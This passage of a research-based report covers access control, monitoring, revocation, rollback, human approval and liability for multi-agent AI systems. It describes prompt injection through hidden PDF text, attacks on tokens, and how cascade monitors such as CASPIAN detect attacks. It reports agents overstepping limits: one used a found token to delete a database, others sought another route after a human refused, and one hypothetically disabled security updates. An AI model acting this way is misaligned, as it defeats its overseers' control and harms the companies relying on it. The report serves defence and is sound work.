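They derive eight requirements from these and compare them with what four common tools provide by default: the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and MCP's authorization standard.

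| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Every permission can be traced to a person's grant | No | Partly |
| Each handoff can only narrow permissions | No | No |
| A token works only for its holder | No | Partly |
| Tokens expire quickly | No | Yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | No | Partly |
| Cancelled permissions stop working promptly everywhere | No | Partly |
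| A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its chain of grants | No | No |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | No | Partly |

The three frameworks were open to all four threats. MCP was open to three of the threats but did slightly better on token theft, because a token issued for one server doesn't work at another.

Dantuluri and Sundi ran the attacks only in LangGraph, using a scripted agent instead of a real model. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code that runs tools, and for MCP they read the specification. "Open to" a threat means that the default settings don't prevent it. Developers can add their own checks, and none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system.

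The MCP column is the least certain. A second table in the paper, comparing standards, contradicts the first on three points: it marks automatic key changes and cancellation as absent from MCP, and logging as partly covered. The main finding for the frameworks is firmer because a separate audit cited in the paper also found that LangGraph doesn't check individual calls by default. Whichever table is right, live MCP servers may fall well short of the specification. The paper cites a measurement of 7,973 of them, in which more than 40% offered tools with no authentication.

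### From 8,100 actions to 1.5

To meet the requirements, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. Each agent proves its identity to the broker. At every handoff, the broker issues a new token that has narrower permissions, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. Every tool call goes through the broker. Without consulting the model, the broker checks the token's signature, whether the token has been revoked, who is presenting it and whether the call meets the conditions attached to it.

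The broker passed the tests for all four threats and resisted 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a caveat or using an expired token. It also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. Guessing a valid signature is practically impossible with this kind of cryptography, so that result mainly rules out coding mistakes. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second, which is negligible compared with a language model's response time.

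The best-known experiment used 2,000 randomly generated delegations in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a pairing of a tool with a resource. A hijacked sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions when agents shared one bearer token, but an average of 1.5 with the broker.

Both numbers follow from the setup. The sub-agent had access to 8,100 actions in the comparison system because every agent there got a token for everything, and 1.5 was the average number of actions needed for the tasks that the researchers delegated. The experiment confirms that the broker limits a sub-agent to the few actions it was granted. It doesn't estimate how much a real company would gain, because few companies start from a token that opens everything, and somebody has to know in advance which one or two actions a task needs. The paper plays down the size of the reduction. Its stronger point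 is that with the broker, a sub-agent's access depends on its task and doesn't grow as the company adds systems.

An attacker who could pass as the victim agent could still use its stolen token. The researchers expected this, and it shows how much depends on protecting each agent's identity key. They haven't released the broker, connected it to any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model. They say LLM Shield applies the same principles in production, but all the results above come from the separate test program.

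### Is the confused deputy really blocked?

The paper lists the confused deputy as "blocked", but this is hard to accept given its own definition of the threat: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The broker checks whether a call is authorized but has no information about what the manager intended.

If hidden text makes the orchestrator itself pay $480 into the attacker's account, the broker would allow the payment because it is under the limit. The broker can block a manipulated agent only when the agent tries something outside its grant, such as a $5,000 payment. That is useful, but much the same as stopping privilege escalation, which the paper counts separately.

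A narrower grant, such as one limited to the supplier's account, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the grant also specifies the amount, very little is left to misuse, but the manager has then made every decision the agent was supposed to make.

Information-flow control tracks where each value came from and restricts what it may be used for. Zhou and Zhang describe several such systems, including CaMeL, which separates planning a task from processing outside data and checks the origin of values when the agent calls a tool. For the invoice agent, a rule could allow account numbers only from the approved supplier list. If the hidden text in the PDF supplied a new number, the payment tool would reject it. The company would still need to accept some facts from the supplier, including the amount due, which a dishonest supplier could inflate.

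### What it costs to guess a task's needs

Narrow permissions are practical only if something can work out what a task needs before it starts. Administrators usually grant employees permissions by role because they don't have time to do it for each task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software could in principle read it and choose the permissions.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), Noyan tested this on 600 tasks from an earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026). The tasks are set in an invented company with six departments, and each is labeled with the permissions it needs out of 15. A small language model learned from 500 of the tasks and then predicted the permissions for the other 100. Noyan weighted the riskiest permissions 3, the middle group 2 and the safest 1, so an agent with all 15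 has a total exposure of 31.

Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of that exposure. Adding the prediction for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%. The same system withheld at least one necessary permission in 23% of tasks. At a company that ran 200 such tasks a day, about 46 would either fail or stop to ask someone for more access.

The exposure figure is inflated because it counts every permission removed, including the ones the task needed. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. Noyan's numbers imply that even a perfect predictor would have removed no more than about 86%, so there is almost nothing left to gain on that measure, and the remaining problem is the tasks that can't finish.

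In its standard configuration, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, withheld necessary permissions less often than the specially trained model but gave unnecessary ones more often. It withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks and gave an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the specially trained model. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must block fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that at least 90% of the permissions it grants are needed. No configuration met both conditions. A newer model might, but real tasks are likely to be messier than synthetic ones.

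Noyan also tried fixed rules in case an attacker gets past the predictor. One rule stopped agents in most departments from holding permission both to read a database and to send web requests, since together these let an agent copy data out. In the three departments where the rules had an effect, they cut exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission of the forbidden pair. Blocking an agent only when it tries to use the second permission should let most of these tasks run, but Noyan hasn't tested this.

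The access a task needs depends on how the agent does it, which makes those needs fundamentally harder to predict. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that must write a report from company records. It could process the records on the company's own machines or send them to an outside service. If a system grants exactly the permissions the second plan requires, it follows least privilege but still exposes the records unnecessarily. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the agent first explore with limited access, then choose a plan that fits the permissions it already has, and request more only if no such plan exists. This should reduce the number of requests, though they don't test it.

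### Authority that changes with the evidence

A grant can also become wrong after it is made. The manager may have set the $500 limit when all suppliers were well known, but the token would still be valid if a new supplier with unverified bank details appeared the next day.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes tying an agent's authority to current evidence that the agent can be trusted with that authority. A person sets a ceiling that the agent can never exceed. Below that ceiling, the agent's authority rises and falls depending on whether the evidence is still valid and applies to present conditions.

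The prototype controls an agent that trades shares through a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the agent could place orders of up to $10,000 on its own while the market resembled the one it had been evaluated in. When the market changed, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose practice orders for a person to approve, even though the agent itself had not changed. It regained its earlier authority when normal conditions returned.

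The system also numbers each version of the agent's authority and attaches the current number to every order it approves, so the gateway can reject orders approved under an older version. In one test, the agent lost some of its authority after the system had approved an order but before the order went out, and the gateway rejected the order because its number was out of date. The gateway couldn't have recalled an order that had already reached an outside broker.

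People still have to decide how much the evidence should matter. Given the same market change, a more tolerant policy allowed live orders of up to $5,000. They must also list in advance which conditions each piece of evidence depends on, and the system won't react to a change in a condition that isn't listed. Shajari didn't test delegation between agents, so it's unclear how quickly a reduced limit would reach a sub-agent.

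### Checking what an agent acquires

Agents can also gain access they were never originally granted. Suppose an agent is allowed to spend $20 on a cloud computer that can only read certain data. The order, payment and delivery are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue that permission to buy something shouldn't automatically include permission to use whatever arrives.

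The system quarantines each new resource. It asks the provider what the resource can actually do and compares the answer with the task's limits before letting the agent use it. It also counts everything the agent has already acquired, because several free accounts could together exceed a limit. A refunded resource still counts if its credential works. Amazon and Google already apply a version of this idea by requiring separate permissions to start a cloud computer and to attach a powerful identity to it.

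In tests with constructed cases, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further test on local containers (isolated environments for running programs), none of the 16 unsafe attempts led to an unauthorized start. Zhu and Wang state that this is not a production deployment.

Getting the necessary information may be the biggest obstacle. A review of 32 published record formats and similar sources, mostly from protocols for agents and online payments, found that none supplied all 39 facts the system needs before it can release a resource. About 99% of the individual entries were missing. Cloud providers and other sellers would have to supply the missing information.

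The system also works only if every acquisition and every later use goes through it. At PocketOS, Cursor found a token in a file and used it in an ordinary web request. A quarantine for newly bought resources would have missed that token. The system could have stopped the deletion only if the agent had no other way to reach Railway.

### What has been tried in live systems

Published evidence from real use is thin.

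| Control | Furthest published trial |
|---|---|
| Layered checks on every call (Malik and colleagues) | Eight months in production at Microsoft |
| Accepting a token only from known internet addresses | Blocked real attempts to use stolen Drift tokens at Okta |
| Broker that narrows and binds tokens (Dantuluri and Sundi) | Test program in a synthetic environment |
| Predicting permissions for each task (Noyan) | 100 synthetic tasks |
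| Authority tied to current evidence (Shajari) | Prototype with a simulated broker |
| Quarantine for acquired resources (Zhu and Wang) | Constructed cases and local containers |

DPoP, mutual TLS and token exchange are published standards that companies can use now, but none of the trials measured how much these standards reduce the damage from agents in live use.

The Microsoft system controls more than 20 agents. Over eight months, Malik and colleagues detected 47 attempts by agents to exceed their privileges, blocked all of them, and recorded no unauthorized changes. Agents regularly tried to use tools they didn't have, apparently because the model had hallucinated having them, so refusing all requests by default mattered even without an attacker.

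The zero is less impressive than it sounds because agents had no permission to change the core systems or network devices. When an agent concluded that something needed fixing, it handed the job to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers had written and tested beforehand. This is a good design, but we can infer little from the result about agents that must make changes themselves, as the invoice agent does. The count also leaves out harmful changes that the rules allowed, so a manipulated agent that asked for the wrong playbook might not appear in it.

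The system wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, whereas Noyan's 23% is a share of whole tasks. If a task takes 20 operations and the refusals are independent, a 0.3% rate would interrupt about 6% of tasks, which is the fairer figure to compare with Noyan's. Microsoft's agents also have standing roles, which are easier to get right than predictions of the access each task needs, but leave an agent with access that its current job may not need.

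Keeping the rules up to date also took work. A typical change took 5.3 days when a central team managed the rules, and 0.8 days after the teams that run each tool took over their own. Slow changes give people a reason to ask for broad access at the start. The faster arrangement depends on every team knowing enough about security to write good rules, which Malik and colleagues list as a limitation.

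Tying each agent to a person has drawbacks too. The person needs an active login session, which is awkward for incidents at night and would stop an invoice agent from paying bills while the finance staff are logged off. The system also doesn't fully solve the problem of one agent acting on another's output. It can confirm that the orchestrator is allowed to make a payment, but not that the PDF reader gave it the right amount.

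## How can operators see, stop and undo a spreading failure?

Even with good access controls, an agent can do harm within its permissions, for example by sending an attacker $480 of a $500 budget. The company then has to notice the payment, stop any other harm from the same cause, and repair the damage. How well it does this depends largely on what it prepared beforehand.

### A list of agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping a registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key not in the registry. Without the comparison, a registry filled in by hand will miss an agent that an employee connected in a few clicks, as happened at Vercel.

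The invoice agent's entry should at least name an owner who still works at the company, the systems the agent can reach and the other agents that rely on it. It should also list every credential, who stores it and how to revoke it. After the Drift thefts, customers without such a list had to find their API keys before they could revoke them.

### What a log should record

A log should distinguish the agent from its user, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends doing through separate identifiers in the credential. Suppose the payment agent has just sent the $480. A useful log entry might look like this:

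| Field | Sample value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | December 1, 2026, 10:03:12 | When did it happen? |
| Job | Supplier payments, week 49 | What was the agent working on? |
| Step | 31, started by step 28 | Which earlier step led to this one? |
| Authorized by | Finance manager, grant 204 | Who allowed this kind of action? |
| Calling agent | Orchestrator | Which agent asked for it? |
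| Acting agent | Payment agent | Which agent did it? |
| Scope | Payments up to $500 | What was the agent allowed to do? |
| Action and inputs | Pay $480 to account ending 7731 | What exactly did it do? |
| Source of inputs | Invoice 17, through the PDF reader | Where did the amount and account come from? |
| Policy decision | Allowed by rule 12, no human approval | Why did the controls let it through? |
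| Outcome | Completed, bank reference 88120 | Did it work, and which bank record matches? |

The entry expands on a sample record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers the job, both agents, the scopes and the outcome but not the person or the inputs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the purpose, the inputs and outputs, and the policy decision. It also recommends recording links between actions and the information behind them, though these links take the most resources to store and search. They are also the most useful part of the record in this case, because they show that the account number came from a supplier's PDF, so investigators can look for every other payment that relied on the same file.

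Operators also need to protect the log from tampering. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's invented examples, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs" at the same time. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. A hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before it, can expose tampering because changing an old entry breaks the chain. It doesn't prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it, so software outside the agent should write the entries.

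### Why a failure is hard to see

Every field in the sample entry looks normal. The agent was on the list, the payment was under the limit and the bank accepted it. Someone who knew the supplier's usual account number would spot the problem, but a search for failed logins or refused requests would not find it.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' logs are large, repetitive and loosely structured, and that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. Tools may also operate outside the systems the company monitors. If the PDF reader sends files to an outside conversion service, for example, the company's log may show only that the reader called the service and got text back.

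Other companies hold much of the remaining evidence. The manufacturer can see why its agent chose the payment, while the bank can see who withdrew the money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the orchestration layer responsible for keeping records coherent across organizations. That party is well placed to attach one job number to every request, but it can't make the bank store the number or share its logs.

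### Looking for the pattern of a cascade

Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, tried to detect attacks while they were still spreading through a team of agents. Their program doesn't assess whether a message looks suspicious. It measures how strongly the agents influence each other, because the researchers expect that pattern to change when an attack takes hold. After each round of activity, it does the following:

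1. It collects what passed between agents through messages, shared memory and tools, along with signs of how each agent is running, such as delays and errors.
2. For each pair of agents, it estimates how much the first agent's activity helps predict the second's behavior, beyond what the second agent's own history already predicts.
3. It puts these scores into a matrix and calculates the two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂. They measure the strength of the main pattern of influence and of the next strongest.
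4. It issues a warning if λ₁, the sum λ₁ + λ₂ and the ratio λ₂/λ₁ have all risen since the last round.
5. It declares a cascade immediately if a strong enough route runs through the team and either the ratio has jumped or the influence is spread over several channels. Otherwise it waits to see whether the warning persists.

Suppose λ₁ rises from 1.0 to 1.4 and λ₂ from 0.3 to 0.9. The sum grows from 1.3 to 2.3 and the ratio from 0.30 to 0.64, so the program issues a warning. In a burst of ordinary teamwork, λ₁ might rise just as much while λ₂ stayed at 0.3, so the ratio would fall and the program would not issue a warning.

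The published rule for a "jump" requires the relative change in the ratio to be larger than the absolute change. This is true whenever the ratio rises, because the ratio can't exceed 1. Every warning therefore passes this test, and the spread over several channels doesn't affect the decision. Yet changing the threshold for that spread did change the early-detection results, so the code used to produce them probably differs from the published rule.

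Tests of the program covered 727 scenarios, 558 of them attacks, in each of four agent frameworks, for a total of 2,908 runs. With the threshold set so that 5% of harmless runs caused a false alarm, the program detected 79.0% of attacks. Its live alarm detected 74.3% within five turns, but the 5% false-alarm rate may not apply to this figure. The program added less than 1% to the running time.

CASPIAN's advantage over other methods is less certain. In the AutoGen framework, it detected 86.8% of attacks, compared with 71.3% for a language model that read the whole transcript afterwards. In the LLM Debate framework, the reported rates are 84.2% for CASPIAN and 68.6% for the language model. But in the paper's breakdown by type of attack, CASPIAN never exceeds 76.1% in that framework, so its lead there may be much smaller.

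A 5% false-alarm rate also means that most alarms are false when attacks are rare. If a company runs 10,000 jobs a day and 10 are under attack, the program would flag about 8 of the attacks and 500 harmless jobs. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. The company could raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but the program would then miss more attacks.

The program works best when it can observe all four channels. Detection fell to 61.2% when it could observe only messages, and a company that buys its agents from a vendor may not have access to the other channels. Venkatesh and colleagues tested only attacks, so it is unclear whether the program would detect an accidental error, such as a misread invoice, spreading through a team.

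After detecting a cascade, the program tries to identify the agents responsible. It correctly named the agent where the attack began in 73% to 86% of successful attacks, depending on the test. It correctly named all three of the origin, the main amplifier and the main go-between in only 33% to 51%. The program is accurate enough to help operators decide which agent to examine first, but not for them to assume that the others are safe.

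### Cutting off an agent

Operators can cancel the agent's job and revoke its token, but work the agent has already started may continue. Suppose that at 10:00 the payment agent schedules a bank transfer for midnight. At 10:05 the finance manager cancels the job, revokes the token and sees the program exit. The bank may still send the money because it accepted the order while the token was valid.

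*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains what each of these signals proves. Cancellation in MCP, for example, is only a request, because the other system may no longer be able to stop.

| Signal | What it establishes | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledged | The service accepted or attempted the cancellation | Sub-tasks, prepared payments and messages already sent |
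| Program exited | One program stopped | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs and separate credentials |
| Token revoked | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Tokens derived from it, stored approvals and accepted work |
| One provider reports nothing outstanding | The work known to that provider has ended | Messages on their way between providers |

Their solution starts by withdrawing the original permission, so that no one can issue new tokens under it. Each service then blocks new actions that depend on that permission and reports what it had already accepted. Finally, a coordinator compares the messages each service sent with those the others received, and confirms the shutdown only if everything matches. If a service doesn't answer, the result is "indeterminate", however long the coordinator waits.

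In a small test without outside services, an already scheduled job still took effect in all three runs that used only cancellation or only withdrew the permission. It did not take effect in the two runs that also blocked the action at the service. This method needs every service involved to cooperate, and it doesn't reverse anything that happened before the block.

Supporting revocation also slows down access checks. A service can check a signed token quickly without contacting another system, but that check won't show whether someone has revoked the token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes checking every grant in the delegation chain instead. The company can then cancel any branch of the chain, but each check takes longer as the chain grows. Checking the whole chain makes sense for payments, while a token that expires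 quickly may be enough for reading an invoice.

Cutting off too much can spread the disruption. The PDF reader might work for both the finance manager and an auditor, and withdrawing the manager's grant shouldn't stop the audit. *VERA* (2026) therefore proposes revoking one link in the chain while keeping any agent that still has valid authority from another source. This is sensible if the manager has changed jobs. But if an attacker controls the reader, the company should cut it off completely, because the auditor's work is also at risk.

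### Retries, rate limits and circuit breakers

When a service that agents depend on fails, their automatic retries can make the failure worse. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* gives the example of five layers of software, each calling the next, with a database at the bottom. If each layer tries three times, one customer request can become 3⁵, or 243, requests to the database. An agent can add a sixth layer, because the model may try again after the software stops retrying. Three attempts by the model would bring the total to 729.

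The usual remedies are to retry at only one layer, wait longer after each failure, and add a random delay so that programs don't all retry at once. A circuit breaker goes further and stops the calls for a while. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes its three states. When the breaker is closed, requests pass normally. If too many requests fail within a set time, it opens and rejects every request immediately. After a timeout, it becomes half-open and lets a few requests through as a test. It closes if they all succeed and opens again if any fails.

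Suppose the invoice agents send two requests a second to the accounting provider, which goes down for ten minutes. Without retries, they send 1,200 requests that can't succeed, and with three retries each they send 4,800. A circuit breaker could open after five failures within ten seconds, then let one test request through after each minute's wait. Five requests would fail in the first two seconds and nine test requests would fail over the rest of the outage, so the provider would receive 14 requests in total. However, the breaker could stay open for up to a minute after the provider had recovered.

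Amazon Builders' Library favors a retry budget over circuit breakers because circuit breakers are difficult to test and can considerably lengthen a recovery. Programs can retry freely until they have used up the budget, and then only at a fixed slow rate. This avoids sudden switches between normal service and none, but it doesn't limit original requests, which keep reaching a provider that may need less traffic to recover.

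An ordinary breaker would not have stopped the $480 payment, because it counts failures and the payment succeeded. To catch harmful actions that succeed, a company has to choose a different trigger, such as three payments to new accounts within an hour. The breaker also shouldn't close again by itself in such cases, since a hijacked agent could behave well during the test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar control. A classifier reviews the agent's actions, and after it blocks three in a row or twenty in a session, the agent needs a person's approval to continue.

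Rate limits cap how much an agent can do in a given time, whether or not anything looks wrong. A limit of 20 payments an hour would slow down an agent that kept paying the same invoices. A rate limit would not have helped at PocketOS, where a single command deleted the database.

### Undoing the damage

The two remedies discussed for PocketOS, delayed deletion and a backup out of the agent's reach, both keep a copy of the data that the agent can't destroy. A company can also stage an agent's changes, holding them separately until somebody accepts them.

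Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built a file system that does this. They first studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. Public reports probably overrepresent the worst cases, but they show that many people had no usable copy.

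YoloFS keeps the original files unchanged while the agent works on what look like the originals. It shows the agent which files each command changed and saves a snapshot that the agent can return to. In a test of 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive effect, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent assumed the change was part of its job, but the user could still reject it at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as they did without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less.

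Staging works for files because the computer controls both the old version and the new one. *Cordon* (2026) treats messages, network requests and other outside effects differently, because restoring the agent's own files can't bring them back. The system has to hold them before they leave or compensate for them afterwards. For example, a company can compensate for a wrong payment by asking for a refund, but the recipient may refuse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suggests deciding in advance which actions the company can compensate for fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit permission for the last group. For the invoice agent, the result might look like this:

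| Action | Can the company undo it? | Useful preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Change a ledger entry | Usually | Keep the earlier version |
| Delete a database | If a copy survives | Delay deletion and keep a separate backup |
| Schedule a payment | Until the bank sends it | Hold unusual payments for a day |
| Complete a payment | Only if the bank or recipient returns the money | Restrict payments to approved accounts |
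| Email a supplier | No, but it can send a correction | Hold messages briefly before sending |
| Leak a password | No, but it can make the password useless | List every place where the password works |
| Leak customers' records | No | Block the transfer |

Leaks are easy to overlook because an agent can cause one without changing anything. MCP lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive, but a read-only tool can still expose a secret. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) therefore includes disclosure when it classifies actions by whether someone can reverse them. It also notes MCP's warning that software shouldn't rely on these labels unless they come from a trusted source.

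Restoring an old copy can cause new errors. If a company restores an agent's records from Monday, the agent may pay Tuesday's invoices again. At PocketOS, the restored database no longer matched the payment company's records. If other agents acted on the wrong information before the restore, the company also has to trace and correct their work. There is little research on rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll back.

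### When should a person approve?

If nobody can undo an action, any harm has to be prevented before the action happens. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions qualify. This is good advice, but approval works only if the person reads the request, and recent evidence suggests that people often don't.

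Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed only six that a person caught, so using both would have stopped just under 90%.

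Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it had made automatic review the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, and might have been more careful at their own company. But the decline within a session is harder to attribute to the test environment, which stayed the same throughout.

People did considerably better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. It probably helped that the requests were few and in plain language.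 Unwanted actions were also common, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot one among many routine commands.

Yan also had some participants first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only about 40% of the excess actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excess actions that the agent asked about. Setting a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment can't confirm this. Some of this group were recruited later, so the comparison was not fully randomized. Some approvals were also reasonable. For example, nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as excess only because nobody had asked for it.

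*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the same habit in real work, across 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The agents' code may have improved, which the researchers couldn't measure. But better code alone wouldn't explain why reviewers approved more without checking more, unless they had good reason to think checking was no longer necessary.

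A company should therefore ask for approval rarely and make each request informative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticizes "Allow this action?" prompts that give no context, and describes products that ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they are at least reading them. Approving a plan doesn't cover what the agent discovers later, so if a new bank account turns up partway through, the agent still needs to ask about it.

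A person's decision to approve or reject an action must also control whether the system carries it out. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) describes workflows in which a person selects "Reject" and the system records the choice but carries on anyway. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes agents that looked for another way to proceed after a refusal. A refusal should therefore prevent the agent from achieving the same result with any tool, not just block one command.

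For the invoice agent, this could mean asking the finance manager only when a payment would go to a new account. The request should show the old and new account numbers, taken from the supplier records and the payment order instead of the agent's summary, and state that the company may not be able to get the money back. If she doesn't answer, the payment should wait. The supplier may be paid a day late, but that is easier to fix than a payment to a thief.

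## Who is responsible when a failure crosses company lines?

Suppose the invoice agent misreads a total, and nobody stops it from paying a supplier $418,000 instead of $4,180. This nearly empties the manufacturer's account, so the next payment, to a different supplier, fails. That second supplier has lost money because of an agent it never dealt with. Several companies contributed to the failure, but none controlled all of it.

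| Party | What it controls | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer, which operates the agent | Permissions, payment limits and approvals | How the vendor stores tokens |
| The agent's vendor | The software around the model, and the stored tokens | Whether a payment makes sense for the manufacturer |
| The model's maker | Training and built-in safeguards | How each customer has set up its agent |
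| The vendor of the PDF tool | The text it extracts from an invoice | What anyone will do with that text |
| The unpaid supplier | Its own credit terms | That an agent was involved |

*Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026) calls liability the most contested issue in the field. The paper, which the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published in March, draws on interviews at 11 organizations, most of them technology companies. Companies that make models argued that responsibility belongs "closest to where the agentic action is being performed", which usually means with the operator. They added that their contracts prevent them from watching what customers do. Operators replied that the model makers design the safeguards and decide how customers may use the models.

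Responsibility should depend on which control failed. A payment limit would have stopped the $418,000 transfer at little cost, and the manufacturer was best placed to set one. But the manufacturer could have done little about a thief who copied its tokens from the agent's vendor, as happened to Drift's customers. A rule that always blamed the operator would give vendors less reason to protect those tokens. To find out which control failed, investigators need records from several companies, which may not have kept them or agreed to share them.

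### Three tiers of shared rules

The Gradient Institute's *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sorts uses of agents by the rules that interacting agents share. Under "singular governance", one organization runs every agent and can inspect or stop any of them. Under "federated governance", several organizations run agents under a shared agreement, such as a marketplace's terms, and each controls only its own agents. In "open environments", agents interact without a shared authority, so each organization should treat the others' agents as untrusted.

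The report examines four practices across these tiers. Attribution means working out who caused an outcome. Authorization here means making sure each agent acts with somebody's permission. Oversight lets people see what agents are doing and step in. Evaluation tests whether the whole system is fit for use.

| Practice | Singular | Federated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The organization can link its own logs and identities | Logs stop at each company's boundary unless the companies share them | Some agents have no identity that anyone can check |
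| Authorization | It can narrow or withdraw any agent's permissions | No company can undo a deal alone | Nobody can shut down everyone's agents |
| Oversight | People can see everything but may not keep up | Nobody sees the whole pattern unless companies pool data | Agents may drift into messages people can't read |
| Evaluation | It can test all the agents together | It needs the other companies' help to test their agents | Unknown agents may hide what they can do |

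When one organization runs everything, attribution and authorization work better than oversight and evaluation, because existing technology can supply most of what they need. Oversight and evaluation are already under strain in that setting, because agents can produce more decisions than people can review and methods for testing whole teams of agents are immature.

A company can easily misjudge its tier. Suppose the manufacturer built its agent to deal with human suppliers. Once a supplier lets its own agent answer the emails, two separately governed agents are negotiating, and the manufacturer may not know it.

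The framework is also weak on vendors. It treats a company and the vendor running its agent as joint deployers of one agent, so a bought-in agent can still fall under singular governance. But Drift's customers couldn't read Salesloft's internal logs or protect the tokens it stored. A company that buys an agent can therefore have most of the problems in the federated column even if its agent never interacts with another company's.

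### A server purchase that went over its limit

The Gradient Institute illustrates federated governance with a hypothetical purchase. A company sends a procurement agent to buy server hardware in an online marketplace, where each seller has its own agent. The company authorizes its agent to spend up to $20,000. The negotiation takes several days, and partway through someone realizes that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permission system. But the agent checked its limit only once, at the start, and closes the deal at a price above the new limit.

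The original mistake was entirely the buyer's. If its agent had checked the current limit just before committing, the deal would have stopped without anyone else's help.

Once the agents have agreed, the buyer can't fix the problem alone, because the seller may already have shipped the hardware or turned away another customer. In practice, the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process, which runs at human speed.

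Resolving the dispute also requires evidence from both companies. The seller's log shows an ordinary offer and acceptance, while the buyer's permission system shows when the limit changed. A shared log could put both companies' records in chronological order. Each company would sign its own entries so that it couldn't change them later without detection.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests several further controls for such deals. Both agents could restate the terms before committing, which would help if they understood "delivery" differently. In this case they agreed on the price and only the authority was out of date, so restating the terms would help only if a person or program checked the price against the current limit. A cooling-off period would let the buyer cancel, but the seller would have to hold stock for a sale that might be cancelled. Before opening, the marketplace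 could also run joint tests in which a buyer's limit changes halfway through a negotiation. A single company couldn't run that test realistically because it doesn't have the sellers' agents.

### Ordinary cyber security or something new?

On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. It had written this guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The procurement agent with too much access is one of its examples. The guidance describes five kinds of risk:

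- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when somebody impersonates it.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure setups, such as checking permissions only at startup.
- Behavior risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a harmful way. An agent told to keep a system running might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. In one invented case, a small coordination flaw makes agents keep replanning and passing tasks around until the system is overloaded. Some then produce false results, which others accept.
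- Accountability risks arise when a decision is spread over so many agents and logs that nobody can tell what caused it.

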